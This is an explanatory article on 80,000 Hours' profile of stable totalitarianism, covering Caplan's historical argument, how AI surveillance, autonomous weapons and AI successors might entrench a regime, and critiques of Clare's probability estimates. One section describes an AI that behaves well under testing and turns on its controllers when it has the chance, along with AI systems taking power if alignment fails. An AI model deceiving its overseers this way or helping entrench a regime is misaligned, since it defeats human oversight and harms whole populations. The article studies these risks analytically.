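# 80,000 Hours' problem profile "Risks of stable totalitarianism"

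## What the profile is and where it came from

*Risks of stable totalitarianism* is an article about the possibility that a totalitarian regime could make its rule permanent. Stephen Clare, who researches international institutions for managing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), wrote it in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. Foreign armies, resistance at home and changes of leader have brought down or softened such regimes, and Clare argues that advanced AI could help a future dictator overcome all of these obstacles. He puts the chance of this below one per cent, but still thinks some people should consider spending their careers on preventing it.

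### 80,000 Hours and its problem profiles

The philosopher William MacAskill and another Oxford student started 80,000 Hours in 2011. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. Its largest funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving. More than 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they significantly changed their career plans because of its work, so its view of which problems matter has some influence on what people work on.

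A problem profile is an article in which 80,000 Hours assesses a global problem for people choosing a career. The underlying question is how much good one more person, or one more dollar, would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks that quantity into factors which, multiplied together, give it back:

- Scale: good done ÷ share of the problem solved. How much better would the world be if people solved the whole problem?
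- Solvability: share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources. If the effort doubled, what fraction of the remaining problem would go away?
- Neglectedness: proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar. One newcomer adds proportionally more to a small field than to a crowded one.

Problems differ enormously on these measures, so the staff score them logarithmically. Two extra points represent a tenfold increase, and adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. For example, eliminating a 0.1% risk of extinction earns 12 points for scale, and eliminating a 1% risk earns 14. The scoring also reflects 80,000 Hours' longtermist moral view that a problem's scale is determined by its significance for future generations, which favours subjects like permanent tyranny.

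Clare describes each factor in words and gives no scores. On scale, he thinks stable totalitarianism might be among the very worst problems if it were more likely. He judges it hard to solve because few readers can influence wars, uprisings or the deaths of dictators. On neglectedness, he knows of nobody who works only on this problem, though he estimates that between $10 million and $100 million a year goes to loosely related work, such as defending democratic institutions.

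That last estimate exposes a weakness in the method, because the neglectedness score depends on which work is counted. Counting only work aimed squarely at stable totalitarianism gives about 10 points, since the staff assume that at least $1 million goes to any problem they have not searched thoroughly. Including related work lowers the score to between 6 and 8, and a four-point difference represents a factor of 100. The official remedy is to count only direct effort and correct for the rest under solvability, which 80,000 Hours considers the hardest factor to score. The subject may not allow a more precise overall verdict than Clare's "sometimes recommended".

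### When a tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe

Clare defines totalitarianism as a kind of autocracy in which the state enforces the complete subservience of the whole population. Most people do not want this, so such states use mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology. The definition is much narrower than "dictatorship". V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, counts about half the world's countries as autocracies, and Clare does not say how many of those are totalitarian.

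He uses the word "stable" more loosely. At the start of the article, a stable regime lasts many millennia or forever, but further down a few centuries is enough. The difference matters because he goes on to claim that living under such a regime would be as bad as extinction or worse. Four hundred years of tyranny would be dreadful, but humanity could still have the rest of its future afterwards.

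In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is only one way to lose it. Civilisation might also collapse beyond recovery, or survive in a terrible form from which it cannot escape, which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves explains that the concept is this broad because people who study the worst outcomes of new technologies worry at least as much about some futures in which humans survive as about extinction.

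Ord divides dystopias into three kinds according to who wants them. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants, a desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want, and an enforced dystopia is one that only some people want and impose on everyone else. Totalitarianism is an enforced dystopia. Ord thinks Hitler and Stalin proved that a regime can become an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its citizens, but he is unsure whether either man aimed to control the whole world or had the means to build a lasting regime. Automated monitoring could provide those means, but encrypted messaging helps rebels, and Ord claims only a credible chance that technology will favour control overall.

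His test for calling such a regime an existential catastrophe is whether its arrival was the turning point at which humanity lost almost all of its potential, which has little to do with how long the regime lasts. If humanity is more likely to fall into collapse or extinction than to rise again when the regime ends, the regime was an existential catastrophe, even if it did not last millions of years and people could in principle have broken out of it. If humanity still has all the opportunities it had before, the regime was a dark age. By this standard, a thousand-year regime might not qualify. A regime that held one large country forever while the rest of the world flourished probably would not qualify either, although Clare includes that among his scenarios.

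"Or worse" is true only if lives under the regime would be so bad that it would be better if nobody lived at all. Clare asserts this in passing, but the economist Bryan Caplan had been more tentative. He pointed out that three-quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years of the Khmer Rouge, the deadliest totalitarian regime in proportion to population, but wondered whether an eternity of such rule might still be worse than extinction.

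### Caplan's argument from history

Much of the profile's historical reasoning comes from *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. If it was by nature, they hardly count as a global catastrophic risk, but if it was luck, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes. Caplan thinks it was luck. He admits that the evidence is thin, since the Soviet bloc regimes fell together and amount to roughly one observation.

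Caplan's clearest case is Nazi Germany. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only a crushing military defeat removed his party from power. Caplan sees every reason to think Hitler would have ruled for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals preferred. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems softened only under their successors. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of its slave labourers. The men who removed him silenced discussion of the Party's past but did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, they ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union disintegrated in 1991. China changed faster. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976,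 Deng Xiaoping had played down the official ideology and in effect privatised farming, leaving a state that was authoritarian but no longer totalitarian.

Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep inflicting mass suffering, not because the systems did not work. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He adds that a more single-minded party could have prevented reform: the Politburo could have considered only hardliners in 1985, and Mao could have sent Deng to his death. That may be true, but a party can exclude secret reformers only if it can recognise them, and Caplan concedes that nobody may have been able to foresee Khrushchev's turn against Stalinism.

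Caplan argues that the heirs lost their nerve because they could see how other people lived. The non-totalitarian world was plainly richer and happier, news of this leaked in despite the censors, and senior officials were the most likely to see it for themselves. A regime can prevent this exposure by shutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops borrowing ideas from abroad and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

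This dilemma disappears if there are no freer countries, which is why Caplan fears world government above all. A global totalitarian state could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its elite would have no example of a better life elsewhere. A world divided among a few totalitarian powers, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as comfortable for its rulers. Caplan expects gradual, voluntary union rather than conquest, with other regions copying the European Union and shared dangers, especially environmental ones, giving countries a reason to merge. He thinks any world government would begin as a democracy, but if it later decayed, there would be nobody outside it to help. He therefore warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could lead to global totalitarianism.

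The writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, thinks protection against biological attack is worth a small loss of sovereignty. Nick Bostrom, one of the volume's editors, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. The dispute is over whether many separate states are safer than one well-designed state. There has never been a world government that could settle the question, and 80,000 Hours leaves the trade-off open in both versions of its profile.

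### From a list entry to a full article

Caplan also worried about new technology, but only where it might solve the succession problem, the tendency of regimes to liberalise or collapse after a leader dies or steps down. His examples were brain scans that expose doubters inside the party, genetic selection for docility, and drugs or treatments that keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He mentioned AI in one footnote. Ten years later, in his 2018 research agenda for AI governance, the political scientist Allan Dafoe named "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. He argued that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, and above all to leaders. In his view, this made existing democracies vulnerable even without a world government.

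80,000 Hours took up the subject in June 2020, in a list titled *Problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities* (Koehler, 2020). Koehler reasoned that people have different talents and that a growing community gains by spreading out over more problems. Benjamin Hilton turned the entry into a short profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which 80,000 Hours published on 23 September 2022. The profile mostly summarises Caplan, with Ord and Dafoe in the notes, but it wrongly lists better surveillance among the things that Caplan thinks would make totalitarianism more stable. Caplan wrote that surveillance would help a regime to root out dissent but would probably not make it last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. In his account, the threat came from sceptics within the party, whom cameras would do little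 to expose.

AI was a small part of Hilton's version. He noted that machine learning might improve lie detection, and he cited Dafoe's concern. He also raised the possibility that a regime might control simulated beings more easily than humans, since it could reset the simulation to a moment before it lost control. He was not sure what work on the AI side of the problem would look like.

Clare rewrote the profile in 2024, making it more than four times as long. 80,000 Hours announced the new version in an August newsletter, *Why Orwell would hate AI*, although its narration feed gives 19 June as the date of first publication. In October, a revised version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. There, 80,000 Hours said it had already updated the article in response to feedback and ranked the problem as an "emerging challenge". By then, the estimated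 risk had risen about a hundredfold.

Some listings credit the article to Cody Fenwick, who also wrote for 80,000 Hours, but the narration feed and an online bibliography name Clare as the author. Fenwick's author archive does not include the article, but it does include "AI-enabled power grabs", an April 2025 profile on a related subject. Confusion between the two may well explain the wrong credit, though this is an inference.

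Clare's main change was to make AI central. He argued that most plausible routes to stable totalitarianism, possibly all of them, depend on advanced AI, and he treated world government, Caplan's chief fear, as one route among several. Hilton, following Caplan, had named only military defeat and succession as forces that bring regimes down, and Clare added internal resistance. Clare left out Caplan's explanation that successors lose faith because they can see freer and richer countries. In his account, other countries matter as military rivals, and a dictator avoids the succession problem by leaving an AI system in charge.

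Caplan had already considered an AI route to world domination in that footnote, where he responded to Bostrom's proposal that a nation with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. He would have to be wrong about this for Clare's scenario of global conquest to happen, but not for Clare's more modest scenario, in which a regime entrenches itself in a single large country with technology it has bought, copied or stolen.

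## How AI could make a totalitarian regime permanent

According to Clare, totalitarianism could ruin humanity's future only if a totalitarian regime emerges, dominates all or much of the world, and entrenches itself, making its rule permanent. Such regimes have emerged many times, but none has come close to ruling the world or lasting indefinitely. Most of Clare's article for 80,000 Hours is about how advanced AI could change that.

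### Emergence

Clare argues that totalitarian regimes will keep arising, using V-Dem's figures for autocracy in general. When he wrote, V-Dem counted 91 democracies, and a fifth of all countries were closed autocracies, in which citizens cannot vote for party leaders or legislators. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives V-Dem's newest figures, 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, 35 of the autocracies are closed, which is still about a fifth of all countries.

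The change looks much larger when measured by population. Nord and colleagues find that 74% of the world's population now lives in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Closed autocracies alone account for 28%, more than all democracies combined. The world's average level of democracy, weighted by the size of each country's economy, has fallen by more than 36% since 2000, and V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. The economic measure is probably the most relevant to Clare's argument, because countries with large economies are the most likely to have the most advanced AI.

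Clare infers the survival of totalitarian regimes from that of authoritarian ones without further evidence, though, and one kind may survive without the other. Re: Russia reports an observation by Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, that today's turn towards autocracy is slower and typically less violent than those of the twentieth century. Still, the argument requires only one totalitarian regime, and North Korea already has one, so this part of the argument is the easiest to accept.

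### Domination

A regime could dominate other countries by conquering or threatening them. Past empires have conquered large parts of the world. The Mongols controlled about 20% of its land and 30% of its people, and the British Empire controlled about a quarter of each. Attempts to seize large territories have been rare for the last 50 years, but Clare thinks that is too short a period to be reassuring, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

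AI might give one state a decisive advantage, a technological or military lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A state with far better AI than anyone else could disable enemy equipment with cyberattacks, react faster in battle and coordinate large numbers of autonomous weapons. It could also automate research to extend its lead to other military technologies. It might not have to fight, since the threat could be enough to make rivals hand over control of critical systems. Clare's historical example is the Gulf War, in which American precision weapons and computing overwhelmed the Iraqi army. This is good evidence that technology can decide a war against one weaker country, but much weaker evidence that a state could subdue the rest of the world, which includes several nuclear powers.

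A regime could also take over power that others have built up. The Nazis became powerful by gaining control of Germany, and a totalitarian party that captured one of today's great powers could oppress a large part of humanity without conquering anyone. It would also have a say in shared questions such as the governance of space. Clare thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Control of a world institution would give a regime even more power, as Caplan feared. Existing bodies like the United Nations have weak enforcement powers, but governments might strengthen them to manage global risks.

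Clare then lists four scenarios:

- Global domination: a totalitarian government builds an AI system so powerful that it can stop anyone else from getting a similar one, and uses it to subdue its rivals.
- Centralised power drifts toward totalitarianism: countries give more authority to international institutions, perhaps peacefully and democratically, and totalitarian actors use those institutions to cement their own power.
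- Collapse of democracy: someone in a free country or a global institution uses an advanced AI system to undermine democratic institutions and becomes a dictator.
- One country is lost: a totalitarian government in one large country uses AI and surveillance to make its rule over its own people permanent.

Of the four scenarios, "One country is lost" may be the easiest to start, since a dictator needs neither to conquer the world nor to have a technological lead. But it may also be the hardest to make permanent, because the regime's foreign rivals would remain and could overthrow it at any later time.

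### Three forces, and AI's answer to each

Clare's three forces are external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem. He cites the military defeats of Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge as examples of external competition, and the Soviet collapse under Gorbachev as an example of the succession problem. On internal resistance, he says rival groups or popular movements can undermine leaders, but names no totalitarian regime that fell this way.

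A regime with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from foreign armies. Clare imagines that it would monitor the technological progress of potential rivals at home and abroad, and use cyberattacks or physical force against anyone who began to build up power.

The regime could use cameras, digital monitoring and lie detection to find domestic opponents before they organised. It could also replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. Dictators depend on the threat of military force, and officers have occasionally refused orders they thought unjust. Weapons that follow their programming would carry out such orders, so one person could command a whole army without anyone's consent.

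AI could solve the succession problem by replacing the human successor. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the military, the surveillance network and cybersecurity, and direct it to keep pursuing the same goals after the dictator's death. The system could copy itself many times and move to new hardware as the old wore out.

### Does AI surveillance reduce unrest?

Of these three answers, only surveillance is already in wide use, so researchers can test it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) did so in China in *AI-tocracy*. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with local police forces' contracts for facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

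The places with the most AI are also the places with the most unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. The researchers got around this problem by using the weather, which local police cannot control. Thunder, rain and visibility affect whether unrest breaks out, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers estimated how much unrest each prefecture's weather would normally produce, then checked whether the weather had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI.

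A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of unrest-prone weather by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and surveillance cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. Nor did facial-recognition AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which suggests the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their recruits had desk jobs. This fits Clare's idea that machines reduce a regime's dependence on people, although in a very mild form.

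The amount of police AI in each prefecture is not random, even though the weather effectively is, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result. The basic estimate of a one-quarter reduction is only marginally significant, though it becomes more significant when the researchers adjust for population. Even if the estimate is right, most of the weather's effect remained.

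A second study supports the same conclusion. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used 8.2 million street-view images to map China's surveillance cameras and compared the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. It reports that cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition had no reliable effect on a city's total. They discouraged protest only within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of it a little further away. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they protest, whereas facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them early.

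Protest in China has not died out, however. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 incidents of dissent in 2025, 44% more than the year before. For the second quarter of 2026, Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* counted 846 incidents, 45% fewer than a year earlier. The monitor's staff attribute much of that fall to a censorship campaign that began in February and roughly halved the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Because these counts depend on what censors let through, they cannot show whether surveillance reduces protest. Even if protest did rise, it might have risen more without the cameras. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who have lost their wages or their land still have a reason to protest when the police are watching.

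Most of these protests also don't threaten the regime. In the last quarter of 2025, workers led 54% of them and property owners 22%, and unpaid wages were a common cause. A government can survive thousands of wage disputes a year if it can stop its opponents from forming a national movement. The Chinese government failed to prevent the "white paper" protests of 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the lockdowns and some criticised the central leadership directly, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

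### Could better AI close the gaps?

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that more powerful AI will not fix these failures. Part of their argument is that even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime and a system judges 99% of people correctly. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats and about 10,000 innocent people. The regime could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but it would then miss more real opponents. If it went after everyone it flagged, it would waste its officers' time and anger people who had been loyal.

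They conclude that no amount of computing power can change this, but that claim is too strong. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million, it would produce about one false alarm in the same city. A second AI system could also investigate each alarm in detail, which human officers have no time to do. And a totalitarian regime might not mind punishing innocent people, as long as everyone stayed afraid.

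Their point that people adapt to surveillance is harder to answer. People wear masks, switch to coded language and leave their phones at home, so a system trained on past behaviour gets worse at finding opponents. Officials also distort the data. In Henan in 2022, they reportedly turned the covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Clare accepts that new technology may help resistance, for example by making it easier to share information. But if AI systems eventually replaced the officials, the regime would no longer depend on what officials chose to report.

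Anastasopoulos and Lian's example of Iran can be read as evidence that surveillance is not enough to control a population, or that a regime can survive without effective surveillance if it has people willing to shoot. Street cameras failed to make women comply with the dress code, and they did not stop millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived through extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for people willing to shoot, and no study of cameras in China can show how much difference that would make.

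The present danger may be greatest in countries that are not yet full autocracies. Carrozza and colleagues note that China added its digital controls to a decades-old system of neighbourhood committees and local informants, while other governments can now buy much of the technology ready-made. If they are right, AI surveillance may do more to help new autocracies emerge than to make existing ones permanent.

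### Storing a ruler's goals

Dictators have long tried to avoid the succession problem by extending their lives. Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, paid for longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension work that reportedly produced a yogurt drink. Even a cure for ageing might not help dictators much. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

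Clare's alternative is an AI successor, and he refers readers to Finnveden and his colleagues for details. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and ask whether AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued one set of goals for millions of years. They say little about whether anyone will build one.

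The institution would first need a record of its goals. A written constitution is a poor record because its writers cannot foresee every future question. With AGI, a ruler could store the goals in a mind, such as a digital emulation of the ruler's own brain, or an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the ruler and could judge new ones in the same way.

The stored mind would also have to survive hardware faults, which is the easiest part. If the institution keeps several copies and errors strike them independently, it can compare the copies and use the majority version. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two of three copies are corrupt is about 0.03%, and the chance that at least three of five are corrupt is about 0.001%. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The institution can protect calculations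 in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread its copies around the world.

Error correction does not prevent a system from changing its goals as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with our habits and beliefs, so new experiences can change them, and the same might be true of AGI. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation to them in different ways, and check whether they agreed. Copies that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. If some argument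 kept changing the systems' values, the institution could ban it, and in the extreme case it could halt all philosophical and technological progress.

These precautions would be monstrous if applied to human minds, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might also matter morally. Clare similarly warns that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, a state could deny them any rights and use them for national goals in ways that make them suffer, which he calls a kind of digital totalitarianism. He does not develop the idea, but constantly resetting the AI that runs the regime and testing its loyalty would be an obvious example.

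When considering external threats, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. It would then have the resources to assign an AI system to watch every person on Earth, though it would probably need only to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. If it had nuclear power, it would survive an asteroid or supervolcano that blocked out the sun for years. The remaining threats are alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and physical events on the scale of the universe. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure whether a single hack could do worldwide damage when power is so centralised.

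They are most confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could survive there by stagnating completely. They think their arguments about storing information and defending against outside threats are solid, but are less certain that AI systems would start with the right goals and keep them.

This work supports Clare's scenarios of global rule, but it assumes a dominance that a regime in a single country does not have. For such a regime, Finnveden and colleagues' argument implies only that an AI would serve the regime's goals faithfully until someone outside stopped it.

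### Would permanent oppression serve anyone?

The post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a more basic objection. Its author, an evolutionary psychologist, doubts that any species that reproduces could stay in the same political condition for thousands of generations. Traits that helped the oppressed resist would spread among them, and the ruling family would change too, through bad choices of partner and genetic chance.

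One commenter replied that technology moves much faster than evolution, so a regime could engineer people to be docile, control who was born, or keep a single dictator alive as a digital mind. The commenter added that multicellular organisms have kept rogue cells, such as cancer cells, under control for hundreds of millions of years. Evolution also wouldn't prevent a shorter regime. A hundred generations is roughly 2,500 years, and Clare sometimes counts a regime as stable after only a few centuries.

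When others suggested that an AI ruler would not evolve, the psychologist replied that an AI with fixed values would be brittle, and its subjects would eventually find a weakness that it could not adapt to. If the AI could change its values, it might keep up with its subjects, but the regime's goals would not be permanent. This argument holds only if an AI cannot change its methods without changing its goals. Chess programs change their tactics from game to game and still try to win. A general intelligence may be different, and Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about this point.

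The psychologist also asked why a ruler would want to oppress people for millennia, since keeping billions of submissive humans would waste resources if machines could do all the work. Another commenter compared such a regime to factory farming. The psychologist replied that people will stop raising animals for meat once there is a more efficient way to make it, and that an AI exploiting humans would likewise find a better source of labour, leaving humanity facing extinction rather than endless tyranny.

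This argument works well for regimes that oppress people for their labour, but less well for those that do so out of ideology or fear of losing power. A regime could also become permanent without anyone planning it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rulers might first invest in enough stability to be safe for a few decades, then find it easy to add more.

### Making the AI loyal

A ruler who hands an army to an AI system has to be sure that the AI will obey. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody had solved this problem, known as the alignment problem, when they wrote. But they think a dictator would need to solve only an easy version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and its values would only have to be close to the ruler's. A dominant regime could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow, expensive AI and spend years examining how each system worked.

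That last advantage exists only after the regime has won. In Clare's scenario of global domination, the regime first has to get ahead of every rival in AI, which leaves little time to examine its systems at length. It would have to trust its most powerful systems when it understood them least. Tests might not reveal disloyalty, because a disloyal system that could recognise a test could behave well until it had a real chance to act against the regime. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading a system's internal computations would expose this, and they think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for such tools could eventually make them work well.

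If the ruler's AI proved disloyal, the regime would probably not last, but its subjects might be no better off. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment isn't solved, AI systems that no human controls would most likely end up in power.

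## How likely the profile says it is, and who disagrees

Clare estimates about a 0.3% chance that, over roughly the next century, AI will be able to keep a regime in power forever and someone will try this and succeed. His first published figure was about a hundred times lower.

### The two calculations

Both times, Clare multiplied three numbers: the chance that the technology arrives, the chance that the wrong people use it if it does, and the chance that they succeed if they use it.

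| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10%: at some point, someone invents AI that gives its controller a decisive edge | 25%: future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible |
| Use | 3%: a totalitarian state has it first, or the first state to have it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to entrench their rule with it |
| Success | 1%: the state entrenches its rule perpetually | 5%: they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule |
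| Result | 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3125%, or 1 in 320 |

80,000 Hours gives the revised result as "0.3%, or about 1 in 330", probably because someone rounded the percentage before converting it. The error makes no practical difference, but the revised figure is 104 times the first, which adds four points on the scale that 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, eliminating the risk would have scored about 9 points for scale before the revision and about 13 after it.

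Clare's wording barely changed. In August 2024, he told 80,000 Hours newsletter subscribers that the chance was "much less than 1%", and in the revised article he put it "below 1%".

Clare multiplied the technology figure by 2.5, the use figure by about 8 and the success figure by 5, but also redefined the steps. Originally, a totalitarian state had to win a race to build a decisive kind of AI, or the winner had to become totalitarian. In the revision, any leader or group that tries to entrench itself counts.

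Clare also changed what his estimate covers. He originally gave a totalitarian state that already held a decisive advantage a 1% chance of making its rule permanent. His revised 5% covers both winning the advantage and using it to make its rule permanent. If a regime had a 25% chance of winning the advantage, its chance of then making its rule permanent would have to be 20% to give 5% overall. That is 20 times Clare's original figure for the same step.

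Clare's revised article was posted on the EA Forum on 29 October 2024. In a note above it, 80,000 Hours cites only feedback as the reason for the changes and doesn't name any critics. Some readers' objections to the first figure resemble Clare's changes, but that isn't enough to show that any of them prompted the revision.

### Caplan's five per cent

Clare compares his estimate with Caplan's. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He doesn't think anyone has the definitive number. He gives one because a word like "serious" can mean almost anything, whereas someone who has said 2% has to revise it when relevant evidence arrives. He also says how his own estimate would change:

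- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall during the thousand years.
- 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide how to use it.
- 10% if the same screening arrives with extensive government regulation.
- 25% if the number of countries falls to one.

Control over genetic screening thus changes his estimate about threefold, while the number of countries changes it 250-fold.

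These figures fit badly with the rest of his chapter. If a single world state would carry a 25% risk and the overall risk is only 5%, the chance of a single world state is at most 20%. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, the overall risk should be above 12.5%, unless he means a looser world government whose member countries stay independent.

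If the risk is the same every year, Caplan's 5% risk over ten centuries is equivalent to about 0.5% per century, because a 95% chance of escape over ten centuries means a chance of about 99.5% (the tenth root of 0.95) in each. That looks close to Clare's 0.3%.

The resemblance is mostly a coincidence, because the two men estimate different events. Caplan counts only a world government that lasts at least a thousand years. Clare counts a regime that gains a decisive advantage over its rivals, even if it doesn't abolish them, and entrenches itself indefinitely. Neither man's view fits a constant yearly risk. Caplan thought world government was hardly a realistic threat when he wrote and would take centuries to emerge, so his figure for the next hundred years would presumably be below 0.5%. Clare expects the danger to come with a particular technology.

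In August 2008, Caplan wrote on Econlib, an economics site, that a world totalitarian order was probably more likely than most people think, but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He argued that no sensible person worries about a one-in-a-million threat to their own life. But he accepted that removing such a threat from seven billion people would be worth $70 billion, if each life is worth $10 million. People choosing a career to do good should care about that total, even if the risk to their own life doesn't worry them.

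### Would other countries resist?

Clare puts the chance of success as low as 5% for two main reasons. A would-be eternal dictator would have to solve hard technical problems and prepare for social and technological changes that nobody can foresee. The dictator would also face fierce resistance, including from abroad, since a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for every other country. Clare adds that some readers might work on the problem to make sure this resistance happens.

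David Althaus, who co-wrote an article on malevolent actors that Clare recommends, doubts that other countries would resist so reliably. In a Forum comment on the first version, he pointed out that autocracies often cooperate. Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan did, and Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea seem to have formed a loose alliance today. Althaus guesses that autocracies control 20–25% of the world economy. If they do not reform, they would, by naive extrapolation, control the same share of humanity's future. Democracies might tolerate this if they cared more about national sovereignty, or about avoiding sacrifices of their own, than about oppression abroad.

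A commenter replied that this alliance is merely opportunistic, and that its members share no ideology and might fall out once they lost their common opponent, as the victors of the Second World War did when they split into NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Althaus agreed that Iran's theocrats and China's communists should arguably be enemies, but he worried that hatred of Western secular democracy could hold them together as long as Western countries remained influential. The alliance would undermine Clare's argument if it protected one member until that member no longer needed protection, even if it later broke up.

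Althaus also questions what Clare chose to estimate. He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. But he thinks it considerably more likely, "perhaps even more than 1%", that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial part of the future and cause astronomical suffering there. That is more than 300 times Clare's original figure, though much of the difference comes from his broader definition of the outcome.

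Althaus worries about fanatical ideologies because they forbid doubt and treat critics as evil. If advanced AI showed fanatics that their beliefs were false, Althaus thinks some would use the AI to make the world fit those beliefs rather than give them up. A regime run by such fanatics would be less prone to the loss of faith that Caplan says softened the Soviet Union and China.

Fanatics may also want their enemies to suffer. In a pilot survey that Althaus ran, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it, so this is weak evidence about what a ruler would do, but it suggests that the wish to punish extends beyond a few sadists.

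In the same discussion, a commenter who mostly agreed with Clare still thought 1 in 30,000 was far too low. The commenter asked whether the regime would need a decisive advantage from the start, whether it might begin as a democracy or even a corporation, and what justified the 1% chance of perpetual entrenchment. Clare's first calculation had already allowed for a democracy that turned totalitarian after winning the race, but not for a corporation. His revised wording, "a leader or group", covers both. The question about the 1% also applies to the 5% that replaced it, because Clare gives reasons for thinking the number is low but does not show how he arrived at it.

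### The route that the multiplication leaves out

The revised calculation still requires a decisive advantage over rivals. A regime that made itself permanent in one large country might not have one, so the calculation excludes the "One country is lost" scenario. Clare's 0.3% therefore covers only part of the risk he describes, since he suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by becoming entrenched in a single powerful country.

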